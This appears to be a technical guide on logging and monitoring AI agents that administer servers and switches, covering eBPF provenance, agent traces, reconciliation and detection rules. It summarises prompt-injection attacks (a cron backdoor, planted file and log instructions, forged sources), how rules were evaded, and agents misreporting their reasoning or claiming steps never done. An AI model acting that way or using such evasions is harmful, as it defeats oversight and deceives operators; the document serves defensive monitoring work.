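A mark means that the agent may have influenced something; it doesn't prove that data passed between them. The eBPF programs apply a rule only after the operation succeeds. They either store marks in a table of process IDs, for older kernels, or attach them to the kernel's own objects for processes and files. An attached mark is removed automatically when its object disappears.

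In the test, an agent's script wrote a file, another process renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring script read it later. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs with each method on each of two machines. Langfuse, which records the agent's model calls and tool calls, couldn't trace the chain past the file because the monitoring script didn't report to it. The results show that Agent-Warden handles this one planned sequence reliably, but they don't measure how often it would detect real incidents.

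With Agent-Warden running, a workload that repeated process and file operations 1,000 times took 0.2% to 1.1% longer on an AMD machine and 3.5% longer on an ARM machine. The AMD figures are smaller than the variation between runs, so the true slowdown there could be close to zero. Agent-Warden doesn't track network connections, files that a program maps into memory, or operations through `io_uring`, a newer Linux interface for reading and writing. Its marks on files disappear on reboot and sometimes when memory runs short.

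*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), presented at a workshop, goes further by recording which exchange with the model led to an action. It intercepts the conversation much as AgentSight does and numbers each new prompt. The kernel passes this number on to processes, files and network connections. When cron later runs a script that the agent wrote, the new process inherits the number from the file, so the engineer can go straight to the prompt.

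Bao and colleagues tried two attacks with Claude Code. In the first, the agent installed a cron entry that later gave an outsider control of the server's shell. In the second, one session planted a harmful instruction in a file that the next session read and followed. AgentLoupe traced both attacks to the original exchange, using 165 log entries for the first and 126 for the second. Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would have missed the connection. This is plausible, but they leave a direct comparison on such attacks for later work.

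They did compare the running time of the two systems, on the same three kinds of task that Zheng and colleagues had used:

| Task | AgentSight, in its own test | AgentSight, in AgentLoupe's test | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand a code repository | +3.4% | +4.5% | +4.5% |
| Write code | +4.9% | +2.5% | +8.0% |
| Compile a program | +0.4% | +1.7% | +7.7% |

Small differences mean little because each task was run only three times in the first column and five times in the others. AgentLoupe's extra overhead in the last two rows is probably real, because it has to pass on a number at every file and process operation.

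The main concern with marks and numbers is that they may spread too far. If `patch-job` replaces a library that most programs on web-07 use, most programs that start afterwards will read a marked file. Nearly everything on the server would then appear to be the agent's work, which is true in a sense but doesn't help an engineer looking for one connection. AgentLoupe limits the spread by starting a new number at each prompt and blocking some transfers between sessions. Bao and colleagues say they haven't measured how often AgentLoupe assigns too many or too few numbers.

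At the example site, the harness runs on ops-02 but the patches run on web-07, and the published tests of all three systems cover activity on a single machine. AgentSight on ops-02 could link the model's reply to the outgoing SSH command, but web-07 would start a separate process tree. The job also reboots web-07 right after patching it, which would erase Agent-Warden's marks before the updated programs had run for more than a few minutes.

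For now, the login identity and the SSH certificate's key ID are a simpler way to link the two machines. A company that wants eBPF records on its servers can use a maintained product such as Tetragon or Tracee. Houssel and colleagues find that such products have strong industrial support, while only one of the eight research systems they studied, SPADE, is still maintained.

### Where server records fall short

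**Encrypted traffic.** Audit can record that `curl` connected to 203.0.113.40 on port 443, but not what it sent. Intercepting the data inside the encryption library, as AgentSight does, would reveal what was sent if the program uses a supported library. It would also create a new store of prompts, passwords and customer data, so it is hard to justify on every server.

**Remote systems.** When the agent sends a snapshot request from ops-02 to the hypervisor, ops-02 records only the connection. Wong and Chen note the same limit for hosted models and remote MCP servers, whose internal actions leave no trace on the local machine. The company has to collect the record from the remote system or ask the provider for it.

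**Root access.** The agent's account can run only two scripts as root, but the packages' install scripts also run as root, so a malicious package could stop Audit or remove the eBPF programs. Sending each record to another machine immediately protects the records made before that happens. The Audit setting `-e 2` locks the rules until the next reboot, but the nightly job includes a reboot, so a change to the rule files could take effect minutes later. The collector should raise an alarm if those files change.

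**Volume.** Suppose each of the 300 virtual machines starts 20,000 programs a day, mostly for routine monitoring, and each record of a start takes one kilobyte. Recording every start produces 6 gigabytes a day. If the agent patches ten servers a night and each job starts 2,000 programs, recording only those starts produces 20 megabytes a night. Selecting events before recording them also adds less overhead than discarding them later. For process starts, Houssel and colleagues measured overheads of 0.45% and 1.66% respectively.

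A busy recorder may also lose events. In a stress test by Houssel and colleagues, SPADE, a research system that relies on Audit, lost 91% to 99% of events, while eAudit, which uses eBPF and does less processing, lost none. SPADE, rather than Audit, may have lost the events, and the test was far more intense than a patch job. The command `auditctl -s` prints the number of records Audit has lost, and the monitoring software should check that this number stays at zero.

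Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* gives the US federal baseline for storage as six months of searchable records and a year of retrievable ones. It also warns against keeping the records only in a SIEM. At 6 gigabytes a day, six months of records would take up about 1.1 terabytes.

**Secrets in command lines.** `patch-job` needs a hypervisor credential to check for a snapshot. If the script passes the credential to `curl` as an argument, Audit logs it, and anyone who can read the log can use it. On many Linux systems, other users can also see a running program's arguments, so the agent might read a credential that the company meant to keep from it. The script should have `curl` read the credential from a protected file instead. Filtering known secrets out of the log also helps, but it will miss some.

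### A minimum set of events

A company can start with the following events and add others once it has a use for them. *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion* likewise advises adding sources gradually and discourages "logging for the sake of logging".

| Machine | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Linux servers | Logins, with the certificate's key ID | SSH log |
| Linux servers | Every program that starts under the agent's login identity | Audit |
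| Linux servers | Any other user's program that gains root | Audit |
| Linux servers | Connections that the agent's processes attempt | Audit or an eBPF product |
| Linux servers | Changes to accounts, `sudo` rules, scheduled jobs, services and audit settings | Audit |
| Windows servers | Logins, and use of another account's credentials | Events 4624 and 4648 |
| Windows servers | New processes, with command lines | Event 4688 or Sysmon event 1 |
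| Windows servers | PowerShell script text | Event 4104 |
| Windows servers | New scheduled tasks, and clearing of the security log | Events 4698 and 1102 |
| Hypervisors | Logins and changes to permissions | Management and host logs |
| Hypervisors | Snapshot, power, deletion and network changes | Management and host logs |
| ops-02 | The Linux events above, selected by the harness's account | Audit |

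Outbound connections from services need to be monitored separately because services have no login identity. The firewall log is usually enough to find an unfamiliar destination, and an eBPF product can then identify the process that connected to it.

Engineers should test the rule set on a spare server before relying on it. They can log in as the agent and run a script that starts a second program, changes a watched file and connects to a test address. All three actions should then appear at the collector under the agent's login identity and the right session number. Repeating the test after a reboot shows whether the rules load again.

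## Record the agent's instructions, decisions and tool calls

Device records can prove that `agt-maint-01` replaced port 12's VLAN list, but not why. The ticket may have specified the wrong change, the tool's description may have left out "add", or the model may have dropped the word. Each cause needs a different fix. To identify the cause, an engineer needs the agent trace, which is the harness's record of prompts, model outputs, tool calls and results.

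### What a trace should contain

For the tool call that caused the trunk mistake, the harness at the example site would record the following:

| Field | Entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Task | CHG-4821, step 5, with the ticket's exact text | Was the request itself wrong? |
| Requester | The employee who filed the ticket | Who can explain what it meant? |
| Approval | M. Osei, the time, and the text on the approval screen | Did the approver see this command? |
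| Model | The version requested and the version that answered | Did the provider switch models? |
| Harness | Version, plus fingerprints of the standing instructions and tool list | Did an update come just before the error? |
| Prompt sources | Every piece of text in the prompt, with its origin | Did the model have port 12's old VLAN list? Did an outsider write any of the text? |
| Tool and arguments | The switch tool, sw-17, port 12, `switchport trunk allowed vlan 210` | Does the command match the switch's own log? |
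| Result | The switch's reply, unedited | Did the agent ignore an error? |
| Time | When the harness sent the call and received the reply | Which device records belong to this call? |

As with ticket numbers, the harness, not the model, should record the approval, the time and where each text came from. Existing traces often lack these fields. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed agent logs through an automatic rule checker, and those logs rarely included approvals and never included times. General rules still caught most of the attacks, but they also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

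Soto's *Observability Challenges in Multi Agentic Environments*, a post on the blog of the log-software company Splunk, recommends recording what enters and leaves every step, because one silent tool error can cause a series of later failures. If a ready-made harness can't produce such a trace, as some can't, a gateway between the harness and the model provider can log the prompts and replies. These logs include the tool calls the model requests and the results the harness passes back to it, but usually not the approvals.

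### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation with a link to the operation that started it. For generative AI, the project defines common names for spans and their fields, so that the same search works on traces from different harnesses. Part of the web-07 job could look like this:

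```
invoke_agent agt-maint-01         00:30:02 to 00:44:10
├─ chat                           00:42:12 to 00:42:15   38,200 tokens in, 61 out
├─ execute_tool switch_command    00:42:15 to 00:42:16
└─ chat                           00:42:16 to 00:42:19   38,350 tokens in, 74 out
```

Each `chat` span covers one request to the model. The fields in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* include the agent's name and version, the conversation's identifier, the model that the harness requested and the model that answered. Honeycomb's documentation shows that the conventions also have fields for a tool call's arguments and result.

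The standing instructions and the chat history are opt-in fields. Under default settings, a trace may show that the model received 38,200 tokens at 00:42 but not their content, so an engineer couldn't check whether they included the old VLAN list. The company should also keep every trace from an agent that changes devices, although many companies save money by keeping only a sample, which is reasonable for measuring a website's speed.

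The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI are unfinished, and field names can still change. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in each of five successive versions up to 1.41, including MCP conventions in version 1.39. In June, the project moved the conventions to a separate repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they still had the status "Development" there on 21 August, with no official release. Version 1.37 changed the field name `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, but older software is supposed to keep sending the old name unless an administrator opts in to the new one. A search for one name could therefore miss agents that send the other, so each trace should include the version of the conventions it follows.

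The conventions also lack standard fields for some of the most important information here. Shah and Kathrotia find none for how far the harness trusts each piece of text, which instructions a summary has dropped, or how often the agent has used an approval. A company can add its own fields for these, and for the ticket number, but other vendors' software won't recognise them.

### Logging in MCP

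MCP has a logging feature through which a server can send messages to the harness, but it has never been a good audit log. Under Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026), part of the current specification, the server may send messages only for a request in which the client names a minimum severity, and even then it doesn't have to. A harness that sets the minimum to "warning" would miss configuration changes, which the specification gives as an example of the lower level "notice".

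The current version also deprecates the feature. New software shouldn't adopt it, and Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) says a revision could remove it as early as 28 July 2027. Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, argues that ordinary logging tools are mature and work better. A local server can write to its standard error output, and OpenTelemetry suits structured records. The example site's MCP server should keep its own log in any case, because it is the last software to handle a request before it reaches the device.

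A more useful addition for monitoring is that the specification now fixes the names of the fields that carry a trace's identifier inside each request. One trace can then cover a tool call from the harness through the MCP server to whatever the server calls next (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This partly makes up for the removal of sessions, which used to group an agent's calls. Like the ticket number, the trace identifier won't reach sw-17 through its command line.

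If the connection breaks before the reply arrives, the client has to resend the request under a new request number, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). The server may already have carried out the first request. The trace would then contain two request numbers for what the agent intended as one action, so the harness should assign its own action number and record it with both requests.

### Eight points at which information moves

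A trace of prompts and tool calls can omit the cause of an error. Suppose the ticket for the web-07 job includes the instruction "don't touch the switch until the backup at 00:50 has finished", and the agent changes port 12 at 00:42. An engineer can see that the 00:42 prompt lacks this instruction, but not when it disappeared or what removed it.

Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, propose that the harness write a record whenever it moves information from one place to another. They distinguish four places. The working context is the prompt, together with the model server's stored calculations for it. The session history is the full transcript of one job, kept outside the prompt. Persistent memory holds notes that the agent keeps between jobs, and the environment is everything the agent acts on, such as sw-17 and web-07. Information moves between them, or within one of them, at eight points:

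| Transfer | What happens | What the harness records |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Output from a device enters the prompt | Source, level of trust, fingerprint, and the tool call that produced it |
| Context assembly | The harness loads instructions, tool descriptions and old notes into the prompt | Fingerprint of each, and why it admitted each note |
| Compaction | A summary or placeholder replaces older parts of the prompt | Which names and restrictions survived, and where the full text is |
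| Memory write | The agent saves a note for later jobs | The text it came from, who wrote it, and whether anyone verified it |
| Consolidation | The memory software merges notes | The original notes, their authority, and which ones are out of date |
| Action | A tool call changes a device | Tool, arguments, approval, number of uses, time |
| Rollback | The harness returns to an earlier state | Which saved states it restored, and which effects remain |
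| Delegation | A sub-agent receives part of the job | Task, permissions, and the result it returned |

At these points, the harness can let in unchecked text, lose something while rewriting, or restore only part of an earlier state. Partial restoration can happen because model servers often store their calculations for text they have already processed in a KV cache, to avoid repeating the work. If the harness deletes a failed attempt from the prompt but the server continues from the old cache, the deleted text can still influence the model. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which this changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding the cache fixed all of them. They expect the problem mainly where a server keeps one session open across many turns. A company that rents its model usually can't inspect the cache, so its harness can only record that the state is unknown and send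 the whole prompt again.

Transfer records let an engineer trace an agent's action back to its source. Suppose a visitor to the website plants a false instruction in web-07's log. The agent reads it on Monday and saves a note based on it. On Thursday, the agent recalls the note and disables the wrong server. A list of Thursday's tool calls would not show the visitor's role. With transfer records, the engineer can trace the action to the note, the note to the log line, and the log line to the request that wrote it.

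The harness has to label each text with its source when the tool returns it, rather than read the source from the text. In the study that replayed old logs, one planted line defeated a simple check that read the source from the text in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged.

### How much the extra records helped in a test

Shah and Kathrotia built recording software for all eight points and tested it on 240 runs of several steps each. Half were harmless, although they included approved high-privilege actions, summaries and rollbacks. The other half contained one of six kinds of fault, with 20 runs of each:

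- planted instructions with a forged source
- a restriction lost in a summary
- a merged note that claimed more authority than its source had
- an approval used again after a rollback
- a rollback that left the server's cache in place
- a sub-agent that exceeded its permissions or passed on untrusted data

| Records available | Faults found | False alarms in harmless runs | Faulty step identified |
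|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style trace | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, fixed and model-based checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry-style trace contained no lasting record of approvals, so the checker raised many false alarms about privileged actions that someone had approved. The fixed checks compare fingerprints, names and numbers without calling a model. They missed only restrictions that disappeared in a paraphrase that kept every name and number. When Shah and Kathrotia removed the links between each text and its source, the share of correctly identified steps fell from 98.3% to 48.3%.

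These results are limited evidence because Shah and Kathrotia designed both the records and the faults, and each kind of fault corresponds to something the records were built to capture. The test shows that the records contain enough information to find those faults, but not how many real failures are of those kinds. They say that live models on production systems still need testing. A company that added approvals to its OpenTelemetry traces would probably get fewer false alarms than the 35% in the test. Zero false alarms in 120 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%.

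The timing figures are more likely to apply elsewhere. In 20,000 trials, writing a record and running the fixed checks typically took 12 to 22 microseconds, or 82 microseconds for a summary. This is negligible compared with a model call, which takes seconds. The model-based check of a summary needs one such call, and Shah and Kathrotia don't report how long it takes.

They suggest introducing the records in stages, starting with actions and approvals, then the sources of text, then summaries and merged notes, and finally rollbacks. This order suits the example site, where maintenance jobs are fairly short and the agent may not need persistent memory.

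### Why an instruction can vanish

When a conversation gets too long, the harness typically asks a model to summarise the older part. In the web-07 job, the summary might be "web-07 patched and rebooted; next, add VLAN 210 to port 12 of sw-17". This is accurate, but it omits the instruction to wait for the backup, because nothing in the conversation so far had depended on it. The next prompt contains the summary instead of the original text, so the model no longer receives that instruction and can't follow it.

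The summaries in the test kept only 17% of users' restrictions on average and were usually worse than no summary. A separate step that extracted the restrictions and attached them to every later prompt preserved most of them. On a well-known set of programming tasks, replacing old command output with a placeholder worked as well as a summary and cost less. Shah and Kathrotia infer that the harm comes from rewriting the text rather than from shortening it, which seems right, since a placeholder leaves the user's own words unchanged.

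At the example site, the harness can copy the restrictions from the ticket before the agent reads any log or device output, so that planted text can't alter the list. After each summary, a model checks whether every restriction is still there, and if one is missing, a fixed rule stops the job or restores the text. It would be simpler to insert the whole ticket into every prompt if the ticket is short. If breaking a restriction would cause serious harm, the company should also enforce that restriction on the device.

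Notes that an agent keeps between jobs can lose their caveats in a similar way. Suppose a technician writes "I think VLAN 40 is unused, but ask finance first". After the memory software merges this with other notes, it becomes "VLAN 40 is unused". Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that found this kind of error in 48 of 49 combinations of memory software and model. Storing each note with a label for its source's authority eliminated the unauthorised actions that these errors caused. Notes can also become false over time, for example if finance starts using VLAN 40 again. In another test, agents that only added to their memory did worse than agents with no memory once the facts had reversed.

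### Finding the cause in a trace

A complete trace of the web-07 job may contain hundreds of steps, and the step that caused the outage may look harmless. For example, the harness may have loaded a tool description at 00:30 that was missing the word "add", an error that became visible only in the switch command at 00:42.

Models aren't very good at finding the step that caused a failure unaided. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, consists of logs from failed jobs in which several agents worked together. The best of the first three methods identified the responsible step in 14.2% of cases. Newer methods do better by working out which steps depended on which. One of them, DeFA, traces these dependencies backwards from the failure and had the highest accuracy in its own comparison. Shah and Kathrotia describe this work but don't give DeFA's score, so the size of the improvement is unclear from their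 account. DeFA has to infer the dependencies, but transfer records would supply many of them directly.

Errors that produce no error message are harder to trace. A study of software repairs that passed their tests but left a security hole found that the original error was rarely in the edit. Human or automated judges agreed on the type of error more often than on the exact step, and they agreed least when the trace contained only the final file. The harness should therefore keep intermediate versions, such as each draft of the VLAN command as well as the one it sent.

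An engineer can also test a suspected cause by sending the recorded prompt to the same model again, without running the commands it returns. One attempt proves little because the output varies. If the model omits "add" in 12 of 20 attempts with the original tool description and in none of 20 with a corrected one, the original description is very probably at fault. This test requires the full prompt, the exact model version and its settings, so all three are worth recording.

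### What the model's written reasoning is worth

Many models write out some reasoning before they reply or call a tool. The harness should record this text if it receives it, because the text can reveal a plan before any device has logged the action. For example, an agent might write, "The storage is full, so I'll delete the oldest snapshots," which can warn operators before the snapshots are deleted.

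However, the model generates its reasoning text in the same way as any other output, so the text can leave out a consideration that affected the command or include one that didn't. Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write every record because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Some providers also return only a summary of the reasoning, or an encrypted version that the company can't read.

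Reasoning that an agent writes before an action is better evidence of why it acted than an explanation it writes afterwards. The earlier reasoning was in the model's input when it produced the command, so it could have influenced the command. The PocketOS agent's "confession" could not have influenced the deletion, because the model generated it afterwards.

An engineer can check some of the model's written reasoning against the rest of the trace. If the reasoning includes "port 12 carries no other VLANs" and the switch's output in the same prompt lists four, the model misread the output or ignored it. If the prompt contains no such output, the model guessed. Engineers can reasonably raise an alarm based on written reasoning, but they shouldn't dismiss one on that basis. For example, a stated intention to delete snapshots justifies stopping the job, but "I have checked that this is safe"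 doesn't justify letting it continue.

This evidence is also more useful for some models than for others. Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well an observer can detect a model's relevant behaviour from its reasoning and other output. In September 2026, OpenAI reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. A company whose alarms depend on written reasoning should retest them before it changes models, because an alarm that worked with the old model may not go off with the new one.

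### Storage and sensitive content

The harness sends the whole conversation with every request, so a trace that stores each prompt in full repeats the same text many times. If the example site's agent makes 2,000 model calls a day with an average prompt of 40,000 tokens, or about 160 kilobytes, full copies would take up 320 megabytes a day, or 117 gigabytes a year. If each call adds 5 kilobytes of new text, storing only the changes would take 10 megabytes a day, and software could still rebuild any prompt. Transfer records for each action and its result would add about 2.3 megabytes, based on the average sizes in Shah and Kathrotia's test. An agent that works from screenshots needs far more space, up to gigabytes for a thousand transfers.

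Sensitive content is a bigger problem than volume. A trace can include passwords from configuration files, customer names from server logs, and a fairly complete description of the network. Leaving out the text makes the trace safer but much less useful, because the cause of an error is often in the text.

A reasonable compromise is to split the trace. The searchable part holds times, accounts, tools and fingerprints, and the full text goes into an encrypted store that few people can open. Shah and Kathrotia recommend making the fingerprints with keyed hashes, which nobody can compute without a secret key. With an ordinary hash, a thief could recover a short value, such as one of the 4,094 usable VLAN numbers, by trying every possibility. If a vendor hosts the traces, the company should also remove known secrets before sending them, because deleting secrets from the vendor's system later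 is much harder.

The company also has to decide how long to keep the full text. Ninety days might be enough for most jobs, but if the agent saved a note in March and still uses it in October, an engineer may need the March conversation to find out where the note came from. Shah and Kathrotia therefore advise keeping the conversation for as long as the note exists. If privacy rules require the company to delete the conversation earlier, it should delete the note too.

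## Detect unwanted actions in the combined records

Device records and agent traces can each be wrong or incomplete, but they rarely have the same gap. Comparing them is therefore an easy way to find unwanted actions without judging the agent's reasons. This comparison, called reconciliation, matches every change on a device with a tool call and an approval, and every change in the agent trace with a device record.

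### Match the records

Matching software can use the principal, ticket number, device and time. The ticket number is the most reliable because it doesn't depend on clocks. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial institution that couldn't link its MCP tool logs to its decisions about individual applicants. The institution then required every tool call to include the applicant's case number, so its auditors could retrieve the whole chain of calls by that number. It had to update some tools to accept the number and pass it on.

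Because sw-17 has no field for a ticket number, the software has to match sw-17's records by account, device, time and command text. It should first group the records that belong to the same change, since one VLAN change can produce several accounting entries, a syslog message, a NETCONF notification and an updated VLAN list. Counting each of these as a separate change would inflate the totals.

Clock error makes matching by time harder. If the clocks of the switch and the harness can differ by *c* seconds, and the switch can take *d* seconds to run a command, the software has to search a window of 2*c* + *d* seconds. With *c* = 1 and *d* = 3, the window is five seconds. With *c* = 60, it is just over two minutes, and in a busy hour with one change a minute, it will contain about two other changes. The software could then match the wrong records if a job changes several ports on one switch.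 A steady error is easy to correct. If sw-17's timestamps are always about 59 seconds later than the tool calls, the software can subtract 59 seconds from them.

A missing record can look like an unwanted action. The network may drop a syslog message, leaving a tool call with no device record, or the harness may crash before it writes to the trace, leaving a device record with no tool call. The software should wait a minute or so for late records before it raises an alarm, and check message numbers and counters for gaps.

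A record may also contain too little detail. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes the share of actions that appear in a log from the amount of detail in each entry. An entry with only "agent called the switch tool", without the port or command, raises the share of logged actions but gives the software almost nothing to match.

### A day at the example site

On Thursday 15 October, the agent trace contains 120 changes and the devices recorded 123. All 120 in the trace match a device record and an approval, which leaves three device changes to explain:

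| Time | Device | Account | Change | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Hypervisor | `svc-snapclean` | Deleted an old snapshot | Scheduled script |
| 03:17 | sw-22 | `agt-maint-01` | Added VLAN 30 to port 41 | None found |
| 10:14 | sw-05 | `t.marsh` | Moved port 8 to another VLAN | Engineer, with ticket CHG-4836 |

The engineer's ticket names the switch, the port and the engineer, so the software can accept the change automatically. It can also accept the script's deletion, but it should first check that the snapshot was more than seven days old, as the script's rule requires. Otherwise, anyone with the script's credential could delete new snapshots without raising an alarm.

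At 03:17, the agent's account added one VLAN to trunk port 41 on sw-22. The site's permanent TACACS+ rule permits this change, but the harness made no tool call at that time, and no ticket mentions the port. Because sw-22 is an older switch that accepts a password, the agent should reach it only through the gateway. The gateway has no session at that time, and the accounting record gives the address of a desktop computer in another building.

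The command didn't come through the gateway, so a lost trace entry is an unlikely explanation. An engineer may have borrowed the password for a quick test, or a thief may have it. The company should treat the password as stolen until somebody explains the change.

Reconciling the records can also reveal an edited trace. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic analysis of the agent software OpenClaw, notes that each tool call has its own identifier, which appears in both the session transcript and the log files. If a call appears in the log but not in the transcript, someone may have tampered with the transcript.

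The comparison has to cover every account, including people's accounts. If the agent found an engineer's password and used it to make a change, a search limited to `agt-maint-01` would miss that change.

### Changes that no device recorded

The agent may also report a change that no device recorded. Suppose its final message on Friday says that it added VLAN 220 to port 14 of sw-17, but the collector has no record of the command. The port's current VLAN list helps to narrow down the cause:

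| Tool call in the trace? | VLAN 220 on the port now? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The collector lost the switch's record |
| Yes | No | The command failed, and the agent misread the reply |
| No | No | The agent reported a step it never attempted |
| No | Yes | The VLAN was already there, or someone else added it and that record is missing too |

A monitor that reads only tool calls can't detect when an agent claims to have done a step it never attempted. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tests such a monitor and explains that without a call, there is no result to compare with the agent's claim. Software can avoid this problem by starting from the ticket and looking for a device record for each of the six steps in the web-07 job, regardless of the agent's final message.

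### Check the effect of each change

Reconciling the records does not reveal the trunk mistake. The trace and the switch's log contain the same agent account, switch, time and command, and the ticket approved a change to that port. Reconciliation can confirm that the agent sent the command and the switch ran it, but not that the command was right.

A trace alone is unlikely to reveal a wrong value in a valid command. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, one layer of a monitor raised alarms in 3.2% of runs with a corrupted but correctly formatted tool call and in 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without the corruption, which is no better than chance.

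The monitoring software therefore has to compare each change with its intended effect:

| Step in the web-07 job | Effect to check |
|---|---|
| Take web-07 out of the pool | Its connection count falls to zero |
| Take a snapshot | The hypervisor lists a new, complete snapshot |
| Install patches | The new package versions are present, and the website still returns the expected page |
| Reboot | The server's start time is later than the reboot command |
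| Add VLAN 210 | Port 12 allows its old VLANs and 210, and the 15 virtual machines respond |
| Return web-07 to the pool | The load balancer lists it as enabled and healthy |

The VLAN list that arrives at 00:42:17 is enough to trigger an alert about the trunk mistake, because it is missing four VLANs whose removal isn't in the ticket.

### Fixed rules for single events

Some actions deserve an alarm whatever the ticket says. Four rules cover much of the list of unwanted actions that aren't part of any job:

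| Alarm if | Where the evidence appears | Harmless cause to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes the log settings | Switch change log, Linux Audit, Windows security log | A planned move to a new collector |
| The agent opens a file that holds credentials | Linux Audit | A script that reads its own credential |
| Someone deletes a backup or a recent snapshot | Hypervisor and backup logs | A manual clean-up when storage is full |
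| ops-02 or a server contacts a new outside address | Firewall log, flow records | A package source that has moved |

These rules need carefully chosen exceptions. On web-07, `patch-job` reads its hypervisor credential every night, so the rule for credential files should ignore reads by that script and the programs it starts. The Audit rules described earlier record changes to files but not reads, so the company has to add a rule that records reads for each credential file it wants to watch.

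Fixed rules are easy to understand. An engineer who gets the alarm "agent opened the controller's token file" at 1am can see what happened and why it matters. A rule also produces few false alarms if no normal job requires the action it flags. However, fixed rules cover only the actions somebody thought of in advance.

### Rules for sequences of events

Other actions are unwanted only because of what happened before them. Rebooting web-07 is normal once the server has left the pool, but harmful before then. Reading a credential and then contacting an unfamiliar address is more suspicious than either action alone.

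Temporal logic, a notation for conditions on the order and timing of events, can express such rules exactly. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, write their rule for destructive actions as

□ ∀*a* (destructive(*a*) → ♦ approved(*a*))

The symbol □ means "at all times", ∀*a* means "for every action *a*", and ♦ means "at some point in the past". The rule therefore requires an approval before every destructive action. A program can read a log and report each event that breaks the rule.

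Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules of this form, covering deleting things, switching off protection, making payments, sending data out and changing device settings. They tested the rules by replaying published recordings of agents through an existing monitoring program. The rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks in a collection called AgentDojo, and 71.8% of 483 attacks in another called STAC. They also flagged 36 of AgentDojo's 123 harmless runs, which is the 29.3% that Shah and Kathrotia cite.

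The false alarms are largely due to the recordings. Each AgentDojo run contains a single request from the user, who never gets a chance to approve anything later, so the condition "approved" is never true and the rule flags every risky type of action. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, where payments are routine, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. Recordings of other agents do include approvals. In a collection of airline and retail tasks, where agents have to ask before they change anything, 52.5% of runs contained an approval before the change.

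A better rule used more of the history, flagging a payment only if the recipient hadn't appeared in earlier account data. In the banking tasks, this reduced the false alarm rate from 44% to 24%, but also lowered the detection rate from 79.2% to 70.0%. An attacker could evade the rule by planting a line that looked like account data, which worked in 94% of the runs the rule had flagged. Kekatos and colleagues then changed the rule to trust a recipient only if it appeared in the reply to a lookup the agent had made. This stopped the planted lines from working without changing the detection or false alarm rates.

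The example site should get fewer false alarms from such rules because its records contain information missing from AgentDojo. Kekatos and colleagues list twelve fields that each event should have, including the time, an approval number, the source of the data, and the state before and after. When events include times, a rule can also require an approval from the past 12 hours or limit the agent to three port changes in ten minutes. Kekatos and colleagues could test timed rules only on logs they wrote themselves, because none of the published recordings included times.

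The rules often gave little warning. In 52.4% of the AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7%, the first rule fired only at that call, and in the rest no rule fired. A person alerted one call before a deletion probably won't have time to stop it.

*SafetyDrift* (2026) tries to give earlier warning by estimating where a sequence is heading. It describes the agent's situation by the data it has accessed, the tools it has used and whether its actions are reversible. If *P*(*s*, *t*) is the probability of moving from situation *s* to situation *t*, the chance *q* that a run eventually ends in a violation is

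*q*(*s*) = Σ *P*(*s*, *t*) *q*(*t*)

where the sum covers every possible next situation *t*, and *q* is 1 for a violation and 0 for a safe finish. Suppose that after reading a credential file, 80% of runs finish safely and 20% contact an outside address, and that half of those end in a leak. The risk after reading the file is then 10%. In its tests, SafetyDrift detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, with a false positive rate of 11.8%. That rate is too high for stopping an agent automatically, but it might be acceptable for choosing which runs to examine more closely.

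### Baselines of normal behaviour

A baseline is a statistical description of normal behaviour, and the monitoring software raises an alarm when activity departs too far from it. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) uses several kinds of baseline for software identities. The simplest flags anything an identity has not done before, such as contacting a new destination. Another measures volume with a z-score, which is the difference from the average divided by the standard deviation. If an agent makes 120 changes on an average day with a standard deviation of 15, a day with 180 changes has a z-score of 4. Others flag unusual combinations of activity within an hour, or an event that rarely follows the one before it.

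Most existing baselines describe people and don't transfer well to agents. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, by a security executive at Exabeam, gives three reasons: agents may legitimately work at any hour, contact dozens of services within seconds, and routinely produce high volumes of activity. Exabeam has a commercial interest in the argument, but it fits the example site. A baseline for people would flag the site's agent every night for working at 1am, and engineers would soon ignore the alarm.

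Agents are also more regular than people in some respects. The maintenance agent always connects from ops-02, uses the same few tools and works from a ticket. If it logs in from any other machine, that is a strong sign of a problem, whereas an engineer might log in from a desk, a laptop or home. An agent's past behaviour on similar jobs is therefore a useful baseline for judging its current actions.

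A company may not need an agent's prompts to build a baseline. *TraceAegis* (2025) uses only the order of tool calls and their inputs and outputs, which a gateway can collect. This method would suit an agent whose vendor keeps its prompts secret. The company still needs to know which agent it is observing, because behaviour alone is not enough to identify an agent, as *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) argues.

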